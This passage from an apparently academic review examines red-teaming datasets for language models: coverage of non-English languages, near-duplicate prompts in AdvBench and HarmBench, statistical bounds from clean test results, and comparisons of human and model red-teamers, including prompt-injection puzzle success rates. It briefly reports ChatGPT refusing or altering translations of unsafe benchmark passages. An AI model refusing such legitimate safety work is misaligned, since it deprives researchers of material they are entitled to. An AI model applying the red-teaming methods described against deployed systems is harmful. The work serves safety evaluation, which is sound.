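The imbalance between languages has persisted. Eleven of Dong and colleagues' 13 datasets are in English only, and the other two are in English and Chinese. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 are in English only. One covers 106 languages by automatic translation, and the other 143 together cover 31. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that the gap between English and other languages grew between 2020 and 2024.

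Work beyond English also concentrates on a few large languages. About 85% of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues studied include an Indo-European language, while about a fifth include a Niger-Congo language, such as Swahili or Yoruba. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few research tools. Nine of the ten general ability benchmarks they examined do, which suggests that collecting material in these languages is feasible. The safety benchmarks largely omit the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, as well as the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Two thirds of the safety benchmarks also make no allowance for dialect or for mixing languages within a sentence.

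A dataset that names a language may still cover it poorly. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore audited each language's part of a dataset separately. They examined 25 such parts in Hausa, Swahili and French, and recorded the best available source for each kind of harm. "Native" material is text that people wrote in the language itself, and "adapted" material is a translation that native speakers have adjusted to their culture:

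| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain these gaps. Swahili has native material on misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election, while French has none.

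The table overstates how much red-teaming material exists in Hausa and Swahili. The native entries in both languages come from labelled social media posts and similar passages, which can help train a filter but are not requests to a model. The only natively written Hausa requests in the audit are 14 prompts by one author. These prompts concern violence against individuals and fit none of the six categories. In a small test using them, the refusal rate was about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa.

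Published dataset sizes can also be misleading. One Swahili dataset has a reported 101,014 items, but it merges three earlier collections, and a second dataset draws on the same three. For one Hausa set, the paper describes 986 prompts, but the public release contains 300. Another is advertised as containing 17,150 tweets, but the folder that should hold them does not exist. Onuoha and colleagues say they dropped this set, but they still count it among the seven Hausa sets.

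Translation fills some gaps imperfectly. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which introduces a test set with 11 harm categories, reports that earlier multilingual sets either omitted Albanian or included it only through automatic translation. According to Mustafa and Wu, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages for a Chinese and English benchmark and altered others. Even an accurate translation covers only the harms that the English writers thought of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, cite a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe. An English-speaking writer would be unlikely to ask about those products.

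The size of this effect is hard to measure. A Chinese benchmark built around local values had an attack success rate of 53% against ChatGPT, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese sets. The other two sets also used simpler prompts, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as culture.

### Who wrote the audited sets

Neither crowd workers nor language models wrote most of the public datasets, so neither is likely to be the main cause of these gaps. People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand, and Röttger and colleagues found that these people were mostly the researchers who published the datasets. Crowd workers and contest participants produced a much smaller share. Language models fully generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. The remaining datasets include templates, older material and mixtures of sources.

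Reusing instructions spreads the gaps in one writer's work to many datasets. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. AdvBench and HarmBench, a later set of harmful requests, are common sources. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count more than 5,700 citations for these two and the main datasets derived from them.

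According to a comparison in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a language model generated AdvBench, while people and a model produced HarmBench together. Faults in AdvBench are therefore evidence about one model and the researchers who prompted it. Faults in HarmBench could come from the people or the model, and neither set is evidence about crowd workers.

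### Near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of instructions within a set to catch reworded requests as well as exact copies. An instruction counts as unique if its similarity to every other instruction is below a given threshold. Otherwise, they group it with its near-duplicates and treat the group as a single instruction.

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 instructions had a near-duplicate in the set. More than 11% had one even at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies. Since no threshold has a fixed meaning, the researchers ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's instructions were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. For HarmBench, 84% were unique, compared with 96.5% of its mathematics sample.

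The 11% figure means that AdvBench has somewhere between 58 and 288 distinct requests, if each group of instructions counts as one request. 57 instructions are unique, and the other 463 could form a single group or as many as 231. Auditors could remove this uncertainty by publishing the number of groups along with the share of unique instructions.

Golchin and Wetter consider the mathematics set a lenient comparison because nobody expects school problems to be as varied as attacks. But the comparison is harsh in one respect, because a mathematics problem usually describes a situation over several sentences, while a harmful request is often one sentence with a stock opening. "Write a guide to faking a sick note" and "Write a guide to faking a reference" share most of their words but ask for different things. Some of the similarity at 0.85 may therefore come from phrasing rather than subject.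 That explanation is less convincing at 0.95, and people who have worked with these sets also complain of repetition. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said that BeaverTails, which lists more than 100 harmful actions, mostly rewords the same ones.

AdvBench's repetition is consistent with how language models tend to reuse a successful pattern. But comparing it with HarmBench cannot isolate the effect of having a model write the instructions, because the two sets also had different makers and aims. Running the same check on Ganguli and colleagues' attacks would be more informative, since some of their crowd workers also relied on templates.

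### Overt warning words

Golchin and Wetter also looked at the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many of them signal a bad purpose, either in any setting, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", or as part of a harmful request, such as "without getting caught". They argue that even offenders with little skill rarely incriminate themselves like this, because a model can easily recognise and refuse such language. They found that models that refused nearly all of the original requests were far less reliable when requests with the same purposes were worded less obviously.

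This result matters when interpreting a low attack success rate, because the model may have learned to react to the test's vocabulary. It does not show how real offenders write. Logs of real misuse could show that, and they might well contain blunt requests from people who are angry, careless or very young. The word counts also combine the two sets, so they do not show whether the model-written set uses warning words more often.

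Part of the disagreement is about what a test should represent. Golchin and Wetter expect attacks to be carefully made, hide their purpose and differ from everyday prompts. Dong and colleagues want instructions that represent common user queries. A request can hardly be both common and unlike everyday prompts, so a set needs some instructions of each kind, labeled by kind.

The warning words probably appear because anyone writing a harmful request for a dataset must make the harm obvious enough for a reviewer to accept it, whereas a real offender has reason to hide it. Crowd workers, researchers and language models all face this requirement, so changing the writer without changing the acceptance rule may not help.

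### People left out

Text analysis can show what a set repeats, but not why its makers left something out. To learn about their choices, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets. They searched two online repositories, identified 107 suitable people, and ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work. They invited 76, starting from the top. Twelve of the interviewees had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

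Most participants had assessed risk for a generic user. They rarely asked who would be harmed, and did not consider the particular vulnerabilities of groups such as young people and older adults. A request for dieting advice can need a different answer when a 13-year-old sends it, but a test that doesn't specify the user can't show whether the model gets this wrong. Nineteen of the 22 had worked only with single messages, so their tests also missed harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot's emotional pressure on a lonely teenager.

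The interviews show how such omissions arise. Participants who reused a dataset usually kept its harm categories and seldom questioned them. One participant favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities, which he thought less serious. Another, whose team was building a set about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed in his home country. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

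All the participants had a background in computer science; 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The findings therefore describe widely used academic datasets better than the private sets that companies use before a release. They also rely on the participants' own accounts of their work. Counting the prompts that mention a child, a pensioner or a recent migrant would show how large the omissions are.

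Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building scenarios around the needs of specific communities and defining risks with people who know the field. Developers have to do this when they plan the coverage, because an auditor who notices that nobody wrote as a teenager cannot supply what a teenager would have written. Recruiting varied participants helps but does not guarantee a complete set. One interviewee who ran red-teaming contests called representativeness "a moving target" because new attacks keep appearing.

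### What a clean result proves

Gaps and duplicates matter most when a test finds nothing wrong. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to 300 instructions, with one reply to each. If its true failure rate is p and the instructions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

For any reasonably large number of instructions n, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. With a bound of 1%, a service that received 10,000 requests of this kind a day could still give up to about 100 harmful replies a day.

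Near-duplicates weaken the bound because a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. If the set consists of groups of m similar instructions, a common approximation for the number of independent instructions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With 300 instructions in groups of three and a ρ of 0.5, the test is worth about 150 independent instructions and the bound doubles to 2%. If results within a group are always identical, it is worth only 100, and the bound is 3%.

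The same reasoning applies to AdvBench. If a model passed all 520 requests, the bound would depend on how many of them count as separate tests:

| Treatment of near-duplicates | Distinct requests | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every request | 520 | 0.6% |
| Merge at 0.95 similarity | 287–403 | 0.7–1.0% |
| Merge at 0.85 similarity | 58–288 | 1.0–5.0% |

Merging understates the evidence, because a model can fail on one wording of an instruction and pass on another. The true bound for a clean result is probably between the first row and the others.

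A bound for the whole set can also hide how little testing one subject received. If the chatbot had passed all seven STAR conversations about personal and financial data, its failure rate on that subject could still have been as high as 35%. A clean result on the 48 prompts about private and sensitive information in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* would give a bound of about 6%.

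All these figures assume that the judge catches every failure and that testers drew the instructions at random from the requests they care about. Researchers who write 300 instructions themselves have not sampled at random, so their 1% bound applies only to requests they would write in the same way. Malicious users may write quite different ones. A clean result in English also sets no bound on the failure rate in Hausa. Even if a model passed all 14 native Hausa prompts, its failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 19%.

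## Direct comparisons of human and model red-teamers

When a test finds no failures, the result is easier to interpret if testers know whether another kind of writer would have found some. Learning this requires giving people and red-team models the same task and comparing what they find. Few researchers have tried, and most of their comparisons are unequal in ways that affect the result.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

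People and models should work from the same brief, because Feffer and colleagues found that the brief can change the result. A shared brief is feasible, since they gave a model briefs based on ones written for people. The model's first attempts failed, so the researchers used a program to refine them over several rounds. People refine their own attempts without being told to when they can see how the target responds.

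In a direct comparison, human and model red-teamers should attack the same target and see its replies as they write. One judge should score all the replies without knowing who wrote the instructions, and neither side should have supplied the judge's training data or trained against the judge.

Researchers usually can't give people and models both the same budget and the same number of attempts. Suppose a human attempt costs $1.70 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a model's attempt costs one cent and succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 attempts each, people get ten successes and the model gets one. With $170 each, people still get ten successes, but the model gets 170. A study should report both results, along with how many different faults the successful attempts exposed.

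Five comparisons meet some of these conditions. Two use Crucible, a platform run by the company Dreadnode, where users solve security puzzles by attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared users who automated their attacks with users who did not. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the puzzles.

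| Comparison | Brief | Target | Budget | Attempts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Different | Same in the test, but people wrote for other chatbots | Unequal | Equal in the test | Same, but trained on the human set |
| Hong and colleagues | Similar aim | Same | Unequal | 100 by people, about 40,000 by the model | Same |
| Diao and colleagues | Different | Same | Not comparable | One per instruction, after filtering on one side | Same |
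| Mulla and colleagues | Same | Same, apart from some changes of model | Unequal | Unequal | Same |
| Dawson and colleagues | Same | Same | Unequal | Unequal | Same |

### Questions written for other chatbots

Perez and colleagues compared the 2,598 opening questions from conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset with the same number of questions from each of their own methods. They put all the questions to the Gopher chatbot and scored its replies with the same classifier.

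Neither people nor the red-team model did best on both difficulty and diversity. The human-written questions were about as difficult and varied as those the model wrote after the mildest version of reinforcement learning. The model's questions were more difficult after more aggressive training and more varied with the one-line prompt.

Human red-teamers relied more on open provocation. Offensive questions made up 36% of theirs, compared with 2.3% to about 19% of the model-generated ones. Perez and colleagues conclude that human and generated questions tend to expose different failures and complement each other.

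To test this further, the researchers listed the 100 noun phrases in Gopher's replies that best predicted an offensive reply. Replies containing "an idiot" were offensive 82.2% of the time, and those containing "invisibility" 46.3%, sometimes after a harmless question about superpowers. The human data set lacked 37 of these phrases, as well as 35 of the 100 phrases in the generated questions that most often led to offensive replies.

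The missing phrases are weaker evidence than they seem, because replies depend on the chatbot as well as the question. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the people had talked to three chatbots with at most 2.7 billion parameters, while Gopher had 280 billion. Gopher repeated a joke about dyslexia that occurs 546 times in its training data, and a chatbot trained on other text might never tell it. A better test would put both sets of questions to the same chatbot and count the revealing phrases that each set fails to elicit.

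The test also disadvantaged people in other ways. It used only their opening questions, although a worker might have planned to become provocative later in the conversation. The reinforcement-learning model had also been trained against Gopher, with the same classifier supplying its reward. However, the classifier was trained on the human conversations, so it may have been better at recognising the kinds of failure that people provoke.

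The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set may not contain the best attacks people can write. Ganguli and colleagues thought their own dataset of attacks was more diverse, partly because it was larger, but they did not measure the difference.

### A five-minute human trial

Hong and colleagues ran a small trial alongside their work on novelty rewards. Sixteen people, all authors or their colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to get a toxic reply from a safety-trained version of Llama 2. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that the classifier rated more likely toxic than not, while the red-team model found 196 prompts that did. The researchers were surprised, because people already know what toxic text looks like, and took the result as evidence of the strength of automated red teaming.

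The difference in the number of attempts could explain the result. Experiments with this set-up generated about 40,000 prompts, so the model succeeded roughly 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 100 prompts would produce no successes 61% of the time. The human result is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, six times the model's.

Each participant had time for only about six prompts, while the model learned from thousands of replies. Some of the model's successes were harmless replies that the classifier misjudged, and people trying to provoke actual abuse had no reason to look for those.

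### Users who chose to automate

The Crucible study is far larger, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Many of the puzzles involved getting a language model to reveal hidden text. Software checked the answers, so everyone was judged in the same way and the results were rarely open to dispute. Mulla and colleagues report a success rate of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without.

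These rates are the share of user-puzzle pairs in which the user eventually solved the puzzle. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. "Automated" covers any scripted attack, whether or not a language model wrote it, so the study does not compare people with simulated users. More than half of the automated pairs also included manual work, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pairs that used only scripts.

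Mulla and colleagues also give the average number of attempts, 472.5 with automation and 8 without. They describe these as averages per session, but that would imply far more attempts than the study recorded. As averages per pair, they match the total almost exactly:

347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8 ≈ 214,200.

On that reading, the two groups compare as follows:

| | With automation | Without automation |
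|---|---|---|
| Pairs of user and puzzle | 347 | About 6,280 |
| Pairs solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8 |
| Attempts per solved pair | About 680 | About 17 |

Users who automated their attempts solved more of their puzzles than manual users did, but needed about 40 times as many attempts for each one. The solve rate matters more for a service that lets anyone try indefinitely, and the number of attempts matters more for one that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

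Users also chose whether to automate, and they did so in only 5.2% of pairs. (The paper sometimes describes this figure as a share of users and sometimes as a share of attacks.) Someone who writes a script is probably more skilled and committed than someone who tries twice and leaves. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across all their puzzles.

The choice of puzzle does not seem to explain the gap. If manual users had attempted the same mix of puzzles as the automating users, and kept their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. The remaining explanations are skill, persistence and automation itself, which the data cannot separate. The sorting method made this harder because it initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual.

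Some of the selection biases the comparison against automation. A user who solves a puzzle by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so scripts often come from users who have already failed to solve the puzzle by hand. This also makes it hard to compare the median solving times, which were 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Randomly assigning users to work with or without a script would remove most of these problems.

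### Models on the same puzzles

Dawson and colleagues avoided the problem of users' choices by having language models attack 70 Crucible puzzles on their own. The models received the same description and starter code as people do. Most models had ten runs at each puzzle, with up to 100 steps per run. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles at least once, but not reliably, succeeding in only 46.9% of its runs. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably solve more.

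Success rates varied widely by type of puzzle. The leading models averaged 49% on prompt injection, where an attacker slips in commands that the target then follows. Even the best model stayed below 26% on puzzles that required exploiting the surrounding software or reconstructing data from a model's outputs.

Dawson and colleagues report that models finished in minutes what typically took people hours or days. The difference in actual working time may be smaller. Mulla and colleagues measured solving time from a user's first attempt to the solution, including any breaks. If Dawson and colleagues' human times were measured the same way, they also include breaks.

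Puzzles like these test who can break a known defence. They give little evidence of who would think of more kinds of harm, because the organisers choose the goal beforehand.

### A filtered set against older ones

Diao and colleagues report a much wider gap. Instructions in *AutoRed*'s Hard set drew unsafe replies from eight large models 44–84% of the time. Instructions in four older sets that the researchers label as human red teaming did so 0–8% of the time. They attribute the lower rates to the limited complexity of the older instructions.

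Two of those labels are doubtful, because HarmfulQ (200 questions) and HarmfulQA (1,960 questions) appear to have been written largely with language models. Diao and colleagues describe HarmfulQA as the product of a collaborative process and HarmfulQ only as carefully curated. The other two sets are StrongREJECT, whose 313 prompts are mostly handwritten, and a 700-question part of BeaverTails. All four sets did badly against every model, so the results cannot show whether human authorship was the reason.

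The comparison also sets a filtered collection against mostly unfiltered ones. In one batch of 100,000 *AutoRed* instructions, only 373 scored high enough for the finished sets, and 42 of those qualified for the Hard set. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to about 22 of the 700 BeaverTails questions. A set of those 22 would score 100% on a rerun, because the researchers always used the model's most likely reply. They could have made the test fairer by filtering the human instructions with the same small models and sending only those that passed to the large ones.

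Another of their experiments shows how much selection and rewriting matter. They took the lowest-scoring *AutoRed* instructions, had the red-team model that wrote them rewrite them, and kept the rewrites that scored highly. The originals drew unsafe replies from GPT-4o 6–10% of the time, compared with 57–62% for the rewrites they kept.

Diao and colleagues note that public prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may have put the older sets at a further disadvantage. Their results suggest the effect could be large. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 2,000 of *AutoRed*'s Medium instructions, along with ordinary ones, the Hard set's attack success rate against it fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. Newly commissioned human instructions, kept private until the test, would remove this doubt.

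Some of *AutoRed*'s successes may not be harmful. In one published Hard instruction, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws, and GPT-4o responded with advice on encryption. When the researchers asked the eight models whether each Hard instruction was risky, six classified less than 20% as risky. Diao and colleagues take this as a sign that the instructions' purpose is well hidden, but the models would also classify an instruction as not risky if it were harmless.

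The judge agreed fairly well with people on a sample of 200 replies. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.83 out of 1. But those people followed the same guidelines as the judge, so their agreement does not show whether the guidelines define harm too broadly.

### The attacker's capability

A comparison between humans and one red-team model may not hold for another model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Feffer and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they replaced their attacker with a leading proprietary model, which succeeded more often against the same targets.

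This makes the result of Hong and colleagues' trial seem more surprising. Their red-team model had only 137 million parameters, while its target had 7 billion. Special training may have made up for the difference, but classifier errors are at least as plausible an explanation.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how people will fare. They measured capability by the score s on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. Their forecast is

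ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where the gap is the attacker's value of ln(s / (1 − s)) minus the target's. Against a target with the same exam score, a person would succeed with 31% of harmful requests. Against one that scores 95%, the figure would be 11%.

The researchers tested no people, so their forecast assumes that human attackers follow a curve fitted to models. They acknowledge that people learn throughout their lives and can use what they discover on one harmful request in another. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, apparently because of their safety training. A person who uses a red-team model as a tool would not fit the curve either, because neither the person's exam score nor the model's measures what they can do together.

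Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most capable model attackers performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. If both findings hold, comparisons with Gopher or GPT-2 probably understate what current red-team models can do. Those comparisons could still be accurate about repetition, which more capable models do not necessarily avoid.

### Cost per instruction

Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on Mechanical Turk, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. At those rates, all 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay. This estimate is rough because the Upwork freelancers earned an hourly wage, and it leaves out platform fees and the researchers' time. The more careful STAR exercise took about 23 minutes of paid work per conversation, including annotation, which would cost about $7.70 at $20 an hour.

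Developers pay for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Prices vary widely, but $10 per million tokens serves as an illustration. If a red-team model uses 1,000 tokens to read its brief and write an instruction, each instruction costs one cent, and 38,961 of them cost about $390. At ten times that price, the total would still be under $4,000.

Filtering uses up much of this saving. At *AutoRed*'s rate of 373 in 100,000, a developer needs about 268 drafts for each instruction that passes, which would cost $2.68 at one cent each. That is more than Ganguli and colleagues paid for a whole conversation. But the workers rated only 35% of their own attacks successful, so each successful attack cost roughly $4.30 to $5.40.

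Human review narrows the gap further. Let w be the cost of writing an instruction, f the share of replies that the first judge flags, h the cost of reviewing a flagged reply, and q the share of flagged replies that reviewers confirm as harmful. Then

cost per confirmed failure = w / (f × q) + h / q.

Suppose three reviewers spend three minutes each on a flagged reply, at the $20 an hour that Ganguli and colleagues paid on Upwork. Each review then costs $3. If reviewers confirm half of the flagged replies from either source, the costs might be:

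| | Crowd workers | Red-team model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one instruction | $1.70 | $0.01 |
| Share of replies flagged | 35% | 4% |
| Writing cost per confirmed failure | $9.71 | $0.50 |
| Review cost per confirmed failure | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Total per confirmed failure | $15.71 | $6.50 |

The model's instructions are 170 times cheaper to write than human ones, but the confirmed failures it finds are only 2.4 times cheaper. Review accounts for more than 90% of the cost of finding those failures, so a cheaper red-team model would save almost nothing, though a judge with fewer false alarms would save a good deal.

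Repeated failures could cancel the model's remaining cost advantage. If three in five of its confirmed failures repeated faults the developers already knew about, each new fault would cost $16.25. Crowd workers would then be slightly cheaper, but only if none of their failures were repeats, which is unlikely when people fill in templates.
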